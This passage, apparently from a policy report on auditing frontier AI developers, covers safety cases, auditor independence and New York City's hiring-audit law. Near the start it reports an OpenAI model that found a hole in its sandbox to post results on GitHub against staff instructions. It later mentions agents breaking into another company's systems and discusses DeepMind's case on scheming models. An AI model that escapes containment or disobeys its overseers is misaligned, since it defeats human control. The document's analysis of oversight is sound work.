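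Nobody was hurt, which makes the episode a near miss. Engineers value near misses because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people for honest errors they report. Without such protection, people tend to keep quiet about mistakes that did no damage.

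OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what a developer can learn from incidents. Staff told an internal model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

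An outside assessor might have disagreed with that last judgement, because engineers usually grade a near miss by what could plausibly have happened. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine if it had not timed out.

The state laws require developers to report only critical safety incidents, so most near misses will never reach a regulator. To see them, an auditor would have to ask for the developer's internal log. OpenAI should have near misses on record. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company investigates every breach of its safeguards, harmful or not, and that any employee can propose an incident for publication.

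### How regulators review a safety case

Feakins and colleagues report that safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations from 1992 have required offshore oil and gas operators to produce them, following the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. Operators are supposed to start the safety case at the design stage and keep it up to date until they scrap the system.

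Under a safety case regime, the operator has to prove that a reactor is safe enough, so any gap in the evidence keeps the reactor shut. If the regulator had to prove that the reactor was dangerous, the same gap would help the operator.

The operator of a British nuclear plant sends its safety case to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The regulator's specialists focus on the parts that matter most, such as the faults with the worst consequences, rather than repeating every calculation. They question the operator about those parts and sometimes commission their own analysis. The regulator can refuse permission for the next stage, such as loading the fuel, until it is satisfied.

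In civil aviation, the manufacturer sorts possible failures by their consequences. For a large airliner, it must show that a failure that would cause a crash is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can run a test that long, so the manufacturer combines tests with an analysis of the design. The regulator agrees beforehand on how the manufacturer will demonstrate each point, then examines the analyses and witnesses some tests. It delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own staff, a practice that was heavily criticized after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions that such aerospace audits meet and AI audits often lack: the auditors are independent, they follow a traceable process set by a standard, and they test the whole system when looking for whole-system faults.

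In defence, the state is both customer and operator. At the British Ministry of Defence, a contractor typically prepares much of the safety case, a project team inside the ministry takes responsibility for it, and an independent adviser checks it. The adviser's job is awkward because everyone else involved already wants the aircraft approved for flight.

### A small safety case for Larch

Suppose Larch's developer wants to show that, for six months after release, the model will give an amateur no meaningful help in breaking into the control system of a water-treatment plant. The developer defines an amateur as someone who has never worked in computer security. Help is "meaningful" if it raises the chance of breaking in within a week by more than five percentage points, compared with using a search engine.

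The developer then argues that an amateur could get help only from the company's products or from a stolen copy of the model. It says that its products have a filter, that the little that gets past the filter makes hardly any difference, and that nobody can steal a copy. If all of this is true, the claim is also true.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks almost all requests for such help | Specialists tried 2,000 times to get past it and succeeded 12 times |
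| What gets past the filter makes little difference | In a trial on a replica plant, 3 of 30 amateurs with a search engine broke in, and 4 of 30 with Larch |
| Nobody can steal a copy | A security firm spent two weeks trying to take the model's weights and failed |

An auditor would start with the wording of the claim. A carefully worded claim about amateurs and water plants leaves out experienced criminals and power stations, and buyers may not notice. The auditor would ask why the developer chose those limits and whether a separate case covers what the claim leaves out.

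Only 0.6% of attempts got past the filter, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 45% chance of getting through at least once. The developer could close an account after five blocked requests, which would cut the chance to about 3%, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

The trial is too small to show that Larch's effect is below the developer's limit of five percentage points. The groups differed by 3.3 points, but with only 30 people in each, the result is also compatible with Larch raising the success rate by about 20 points. The auditor would ask for a much larger trial and would check whether the participants had enough time and reason to try hard.

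If testers spend two weeks trying to steal a model's weights and fail, that is weak evidence that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a password. The auditor would ask who can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice.

These objections all challenge the evidence. The auditor also has to challenge the argument, whose weak point is the word "only". If the company lets business customers fine-tune Larch on their own data, a customer could train away its refusals. That is a third way to get help, and none of the evidence covers it, so a larger trial or a longer burglary wouldn't make the conclusion follow.

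### Safety cases at AI developers

Safety cases reached AI companies mainly through researchers and governments. Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024, and its staff have since published sketches and templates for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. In the Institute's *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and meet the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written something similar into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's version, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, is an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable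 levels.

Google DeepMind published a full example in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

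*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly but found problems at almost every level. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also wasn't clear whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions.

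The reviewers' most important objection was to the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company. The reviewers responded with two accidents in which a single change got through ordinary checks and caused serious damage, though nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

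Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and neither that case nor CrowdStrike's involved anyone who meant harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case alone casts serious doubt on the premise. If a careless engineer can cause that much damage under normal oversight, a hostile model with the same access might not need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found this mostly by reading public documents, with very little help from DeepMind. An auditor with access to the company's records could presumably have found more.

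OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke out of isolation and into another company's systems in July 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

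OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short. This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed, as in a nuclear plant, but OpenAI also acts as the regulator. Its internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider can withhold permission.

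Safety engineers have their own objections to how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that developers make most AI safety cases after finishing the model, when they test whether it does anything terrible. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during tests. They also found a template that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before training continues partly addresses the first objection.

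### The Nimrod inquiry

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they invite people to argue for a conclusion they have already reached. The author knows from the start that the system must be judged safe, so it is natural to look for evidence that supports this and to treat each hazard as an item to check off. Feakins and colleagues note that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a version of this criticism. He thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

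The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, recalled that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

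The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, named the manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence as responsible, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech to the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference, he described the result as a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe when it manifestly was not.

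An AI team that starts its safety case a month before a launch is in much the same position as the team that wrote the Nimrod's after 30 years of successful flights. AI developers don't have such a record to make them complacent, but with the release date so close, everyone around the team already expects it to conclude that the system is safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but proposed shorter documents called "risk cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He meant the new name to keep attention on danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

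A more common reply is that someone independent must challenge the safety case. This is right, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser and still caught fire. Assessors also need the time and authority to look for dangers the case leaves out, so the DeepMind reviewers recommend that assessors do their own analysis of how the system could cause harm and compare it with the developer's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on site to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes.

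Another reply is to make the authors list the reasons to doubt their argument, which engineers call defeaters. For Larch, the list might include a published trick that gets past the filter, a product that runs without the filter, and customers' fine-tuning. For each defeater, the developer would state how it would detect the problem and how it would respond, such as by suspending the product within a day. The DeepMind reviewers examined the whole argument this way, with two people each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They also drafted cases for the opposite conclusion.

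A list of defeaters gives an auditor something definite to check, and it makes an author who ignores an obvious problem look bad. But the list can't include a danger nobody has thought of, so independent challenge is probably more important, and the list is most useful when the challengers can add to it.

### Dividing the work

Financial auditors and safety engineers fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

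| | Financial auditing | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed | The company's account of itself contains no material error | The system is safe enough for a stated use |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Managers must prepare the account and supply evidence; the auditor must gather enough to justify an opinion | The operator must convince the regulator before going ahead |
| What counts as evidence | Records, samples, tests of controls, confirmation from outsiders | Hazard analyses, design decisions, tests, operating experience, near misses |
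| How it typically fails | The auditor misses a fraud, or correctly approves the accounts of a company that is about to collapse | The authors produce a long, orderly argument that leaves out the real danger |

Accounting methods suit questions about what happened, such as whether the developer ran the required tests and whether its log of near misses is complete. An auditor can answer these by sampling records and comparing them with one another, without deciding how dangerous the model is.

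Safety engineering methods suit questions about whether precautions are enough, such as whether a safety framework leaves out an important hazard, whether its thresholds make sense, whether two safeguards could fail together, and whether a model is ready for use outside the laboratory. Answering these questions takes people who know how models fail and how attackers work. They will disagree more often than accountants do about a bank balance, so they need to give their reasons.

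The two kinds of work also depend on each other. If the safety case for Larch relies on the filter running in every product, someone has to check the logs, and sampling them as an accountant would is a good way to do it. Even if the logs are perfect, someone still has to ask about the customers who fine-tune the model.

The Illinois audit is closer to the accountants' approach, because it tests compliance with the developer's own framework. If that framework commits the developer to writing a safety case before each release, the auditor will have to check that the developer wrote one. The Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether the safety case is sound.

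## Which systems, risks and rules an audit covers

The Illinois legislature has decided that auditors will check whether a developer complied with one section of the Act. In most other AI audits, the auditor and the company decide together which systems to examine, which risks to consider and which rules to apply. A reader who doesn't know what they chose can easily think a clean report covers more than it does.

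### Models, systems and organisations

An audit can examine a model, a deployed system or an organisation. A model is the trained network itself. An auditor might check a claim that Larch scores below 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A deployed system is the model plus everything that affects what it does in use, such as the company's standing instructions, the filters, the tools it can operate and the screens where people read its answers. An auditor of the system might confirm that the filter checks every discharge letter. An organisation is the whole company, including all its models, computers, staff and decision-making processes. An auditor of the organisation might check that nobody can release a model without the approval the safety framework requires.

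Models are the easiest to audit because their weights stay the same during testing, but Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should concentrate on the company as a whole. They call judging the whole by one part an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it. In each case, the auditor's finding can be correct and still mislead the people who rely on it.

Portfolio blindness means auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved product. Suppose an auditor tests the public version of a model called Larch and correctly concludes that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company also has a version that never refuses, which its security team uses to look for flaws, and another that it fine-tuned for a bank. The audit covered neither, but the company's customers assume the findings apply to every version of Larch.

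Configuration drift occurs when the settings in use differ from the ones the auditor tested. The auditor might test Larch with web search switched off and a filter that blocks any request it rates as at least 50% likely to be dangerous. A month later customers complain about refusals, so engineers raise the threshold to 80% and switch on web search. The weights haven't changed, so the company can truthfully say it sells the model the auditor examined. The settings can differ even on the day of the audit if the company gives the auditor a test copy with stricter settings than the public one.

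Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. Larch's developer trains it to leave the allergy line blank when a patient's records contradict each other, and an auditor confirms that it does this instead of guessing. The hospital's records software also passes its tests, including one that checks whether it prints "no known allergies" when the line is blank. When the two products are used together, a family doctor reads that a patient with a disputed penicillin allergy has no known allergies. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, largely to failures in how parts of a system worked together. The manufacturer changed the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

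Finally, an auditor can test security in the wrong place. Specialists might attack Larch's public service for three weeks without getting past the login or reaching another customer's data, while 300 employees can copy the weights from the storage system that the company uses for training. Anyone with a copy could run it without the login, the usage limits or the filter. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and they think there have probably been many more cases that aren't public.

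To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. A large amount of unexplained computing may be the only sign of a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Interviews might reveal that any engineer can change a filter's threshold without asking, in which case the auditor shouldn't rely on last month's test.

No auditor can test every version of every model in depth. As a less demanding precaution, the company could list all its models and systems, and the auditor could check that the list is complete and say in the report which ones it tested. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to list the assumptions under which the parts examined represent the whole company.

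### Which risks count

Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to risks directly traceable to something a company did or failed to do, and sort these risks into four categories. The table gives their January 2026 assessment of how far existing rules covered each category.

| Category | Example | Developers' own policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
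| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | A model permanently deletes important files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | A spy copies a model's weights | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The categories leave out structural risks, which arise as AI changes the society around it. For example, people may lose skills they no longer practise, or power cuts may do more damage once much of the economy depends on AI. Brundage and colleagues didn't design their framework for such risks, though they don't object to auditing them. Leaving them out seems reasonable, since an auditor could hardly hold one developer responsible for a nationwide loss of skills.

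They checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. The check is useful, but an incident database is more likely to include harms that happen to a particular person on a particular day than small errors that nobody notices.

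### Everyday harms and the companies that deploy models

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

Suppose Larch gets a dose wrong in one letter in 2,000 and the pharmacists miss it. A hospital that sends 40,000 letters a year would send 20 with wrong doses, and 500 such hospitals would send 10,000. Brundage and colleagues' category of unintended behaviour is broad enough to include these errors, but the American state laws are too narrow to cover them. An auditor who checked only a framework for catastrophic risks would have no reason to read the letters.

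The hospital also falls outside most proposals. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy other companies' models. They argue that improving one model improves everything built on it, and that an audit of the hospital's service couldn't be fully credible unless someone had also audited the underlying model. But they say high-risk uses also need their own assessments.

Davis and colleagues are more worried about deployers, the companies that build products on other firms' models. A few suppliers provide models for millions of products, and deployers may be held responsible for failures they can do little to prevent. Their example is Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form. An auditor of Belo could have asked what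 would happen if its supplier cut it off, but an audit of Claude's safety would not have warned Belo's customers about this risk.

Deployers don't yet have many proven methods. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on audits that cover how a whole system fits together, not only the model. Nearly two-thirds of the works proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common application, at about a third of the works, followed by hiring at 12%.

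It makes sense to audit developers first for risks such as weapons and stolen weights, because a hospital can do almost nothing about them. Wrong doses are better audited at the hospital, where the errors appear and a pharmacist can catch them. Some problems, such as the blank allergy line, would be found only by auditing both, because the developer can't see the hospital's records software and the hospital can't see how Larch was trained.

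### The developer's framework, the law or a standard

An auditor can take the criteria from the developer's own framework, from the law or from a technical standard. Brundage and colleagues would use all three, with industry best practice where no formal standard exists.

The framework is the easiest place to start because it concerns the developer's actual models and the company has publicly promised to follow it. The hospital can learn from an audit against the framework whether Larch's developer does what it promised. However, as in Illinois, a company that makes weak promises can get a clean report by keeping them.

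The audit also gives the developer a reason to promise less. If a company promises in its framework to run six specific tests on every model before release, an auditor can discover that it ran only five, but it is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise to "conduct appropriate testing". Requiring audits could therefore make frameworks vaguer, unless the law also demands specific commitments. Auditors could discourage this by reporting every promise that the company weakened or removed during the year.

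A developer can't rewrite the law, and its competitors have to follow the same one. But legislators often use general words, partly to avoid revising a statute every time the technology changes. If a law requires "adequate" protection of a model's weights, one auditor might take this to mean protection against criminals, and another might take it to mean protection against foreign intelligence services. They could agree on every fact about the same company and still give opposite opinions, so a clean report would show only that the auditor who wrote it found the protection adequate.

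Before accountants accept work on something other than past financial information, the international standard ISAE 3000 requires them to consider whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would apply them in reasonably consistent ways, so "adequate" is not a reliable criterion. A developer's own framework may well be reliable, but it could easily be incomplete or biased in the developer's favour. Auditors of AI systems could apply the same test to their criteria and publish the result with their opinion.

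### Technical standards

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Larch's developer might be certified against, was published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to manage its risks, adopt an AI policy, consider how its systems affect people and carry out internal audits. The organisation must also state which of the controls listed in an annex it applies and justify leaving out the others.

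This makes the standard flexible enough for both a hospital and a frontier developer, but it also limits what a certificate proves. The organisation decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so a certificate might cover customer service and leave out the research laboratory. The standard also sets no maximum level of risk, so two certified companies can accept very different levels.

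ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It should make certificates from different firms more comparable, but it adds no requirements for the organisations being audited.

If a company follows a "harmonised" European standard, regulators presume that it meets the parts of the EU's AI Act that the standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff. ISO/IEC 42001 was not a sufficient substitute because it is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

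The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. They released a draft on quality management for public comment that October, and in November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Companies that prepared in the meantime had to work from the Act's general wording. The Commission requested these standards for high-risk systems, so even when complete they won't settle how to audit a frontier model. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the voluntary code of practice instead.

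### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate a few specific numbers about software that helps employers choose staff. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

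The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 of 60 men and 24 of 60 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

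American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may discriminate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. The law also doesn't require auditors to examine discrimination by age or disability.

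The law also has a large gap because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. Two employers can therefore have different duties for identical software, depending on how they say they use it.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers for an audit report and a notice to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

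Wright and colleagues found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

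Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because rejected candidates could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were withholding bad results, but their figures are what one would expect if they were.

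In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This result is a little closer to the earlier one than it seems, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

They also found that the numbers were less exact than they looked, because in 83% of the audits the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and the auditor left them out. Suppose that in the earlier example another 60 people applied without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 24 of 120 women, and the impact ratio was 0.4. If it advanced them all, the ratio was 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that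 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The law specifies the formula auditors must use but not the data that goes into it. Auditors can use "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough real applicants, and about 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats anyone. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that contained few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let auditors exclude some periods of historical data if they disclose it, and mostly leave them to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence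 to collect.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city department's enforcement of the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

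The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made decisions by algorithms an early priority, with more money and staff. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Broad or narrow

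The Center for Democracy and Technology cites Local Law 144 as an audit requirement too narrow to change employers' behaviour in any meaningful way. The law did have little effect, but probably mainly because employers could decide for themselves whether it applied and had little reason to fear the city if they decided wrongly. Auditors had to calculate only a few numbers, but a longer list of tests would have made no difference to an employer that never hired an auditor. Wright and colleagues would instead define the tools by their purpose, so that the law covers any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer says about how it uses the score. The state laws on frontier AI are harder to avoid in this way because they apply according to computing power and revenue.

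Narrow audits are cheap, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to automate much of the work. The results of narrow audits can also be compared and checked, which would not be possible if auditors wrote essays on whether employers had a responsible attitude to hiring. Gerchick and colleagues combined the work of 11 auditors into one dataset and recalculated it, and the Comptroller's staff could show that the city had missed violations.

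A broad audit has fewer blind spots, but the auditor has less time to check each claim. With 1,000 hours, an auditor can spend 500 on each of two claims about Larch or 20 on each of 50. Broad conclusions are also harder to prove wrong. If an auditor reports that a developer "manages its risks well" and a disaster follows, the auditor can always say the developer was unlucky.

The most promising compromise is for every auditor to carry out a small set of checks in the same way and be free to investigate whatever else looks dangerous. The common checks could include the complete list of models and systems, the tests the framework requires and the controls on who can copy the weights. Readers could use the results of these checks to compare developers, and treat the rest of the report as one auditor's informed judgement.

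## Who audits, who pays and who oversees the auditors

Readers can rely on an auditor's judgement only if the auditor was free to reach an unwelcome judgement. If the company that makes Larch hires an auditor whose sister runs the company's safety team, the auditor may be fair, but the hospital can't know that and would be sensible to discount the report.

Accountants distinguish between independence in fact, which means only the evidence affects the auditor's conclusion, and independence in appearance, which means a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that. An auditor whose sister works at the company may be independent in fact but not in appearance. An auditor who has no visible ties but privately hopes for a job there may appear independent without being so. Regulators can't inspect an auditor's state of mind, so their rules mostly deal with visible ties such as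 shares, relatives and consulting contracts.

### From internal auditors to government testers

Internal auditors are usually the developer's own employees, which makes them the least independent of its possible auditors. They check the company's governance and controls, and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to staff the job. The company can use its own employees, outsource the work, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. They favour the third option because it lets a company keep its most sensitive secrets among its own staff and still gain some credibility from the outside specialists.

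Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to reassure outsiders on its own. It can still be very useful to the board, which may otherwise hear only what managers choose to tell it.

A developer can't promote or demote an outside auditor, who also has other clients, but it chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can pick someone else next year. The Illinois Act uses this arrangement. Under another proposal, the state would license private verification organisations. Developers would probably still choose among them, but the state could revoke the licence of a lenient one.

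Government testers don't need fees from developers, but in the United States they rely on developers to cooperate. The accounting firm EY, which sells audits, reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements announced in May 2026. In a June executive order, President Trump asked developers for a month of access before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

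The government did not publish its framework for these reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to release it. The testers may well be independent, but outsiders can't easily judge this while the rules are secret.

### The argument against letting companies pay

The argument against having auditees pay their auditors has three premises. The first is that auditors want repeat business, because they spend much of the first year learning how a client works and recover the cost of that work only if the client keeps them.

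The second premise is that the developer being audited can choose its auditor. It can get leniency without asking for it by hiring a firm with a reputation for being easy to work with. Strict firms then lose clients to lenient ones, even if everyone involved believes they are being honest.

The third is that outsiders can't see the quality of the work. The hospital sees a signed opinion, which looks much the same after 100 hours of work as after 1,000. If buyers could tell a careful audit from a careless one, developers would have a reason to pay for the careful one.

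If all three premises are true, auditors profit from being lenient. Suppose Larch's auditor earns $1 million a year from the contract and expects to keep it for ten years unless it reports something embarrassing. The auditor then discovers that the developer skipped a required test. Reporting this could cost it $10 million in fees. Hiding it would cost $50 million in lawsuits and lost clients if someone found out, but with a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is only $2.5 million. Staying silent has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%.

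Auditors often reply that their reputation is all they have to sell. They are right, which is why the penalty in the example is as high as $50 million, but bad work damages their reputation only if somebody discovers it.

Credit ratings provide some evidence for the argument. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

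### Enron, Wirecard and Boeing

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had received about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues fault Andersen both for auditing arrangements it had helped to design and for rewarding staff who kept clients happy.

The three premises fit Enron well, but a common limit on how much of an audit firm's fees can come from one client would not have flagged it. Some professions consider an auditor too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The partners who handled the Enron account depended on it far more than the firm did, so a limit for AI auditors should also apply to the office or the lead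 auditor.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Brundage and colleagues treat both Wirecard and Enron as examples of pressure to keep a large client. Wirecard is weaker evidence than Enron because its managers set out to deceive EY, and an auditor on a government salary might also have believed them.

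By one count, Boeing's own employees certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. That percentage is weak evidence of a problem, since many parts of an aircraft are routine. More worryingly, 39% of surveyed employees who did such work felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. They could have lost their only job, whereas an outside auditor can survive losing one client. In 2020, after the two crashes, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

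These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often companies pay for an audit and get an honest one, or whether a different audit system would have done better. To find out, researchers need to compare two audit systems operating at the same time.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues made that comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The system had many of the usual safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

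Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

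1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
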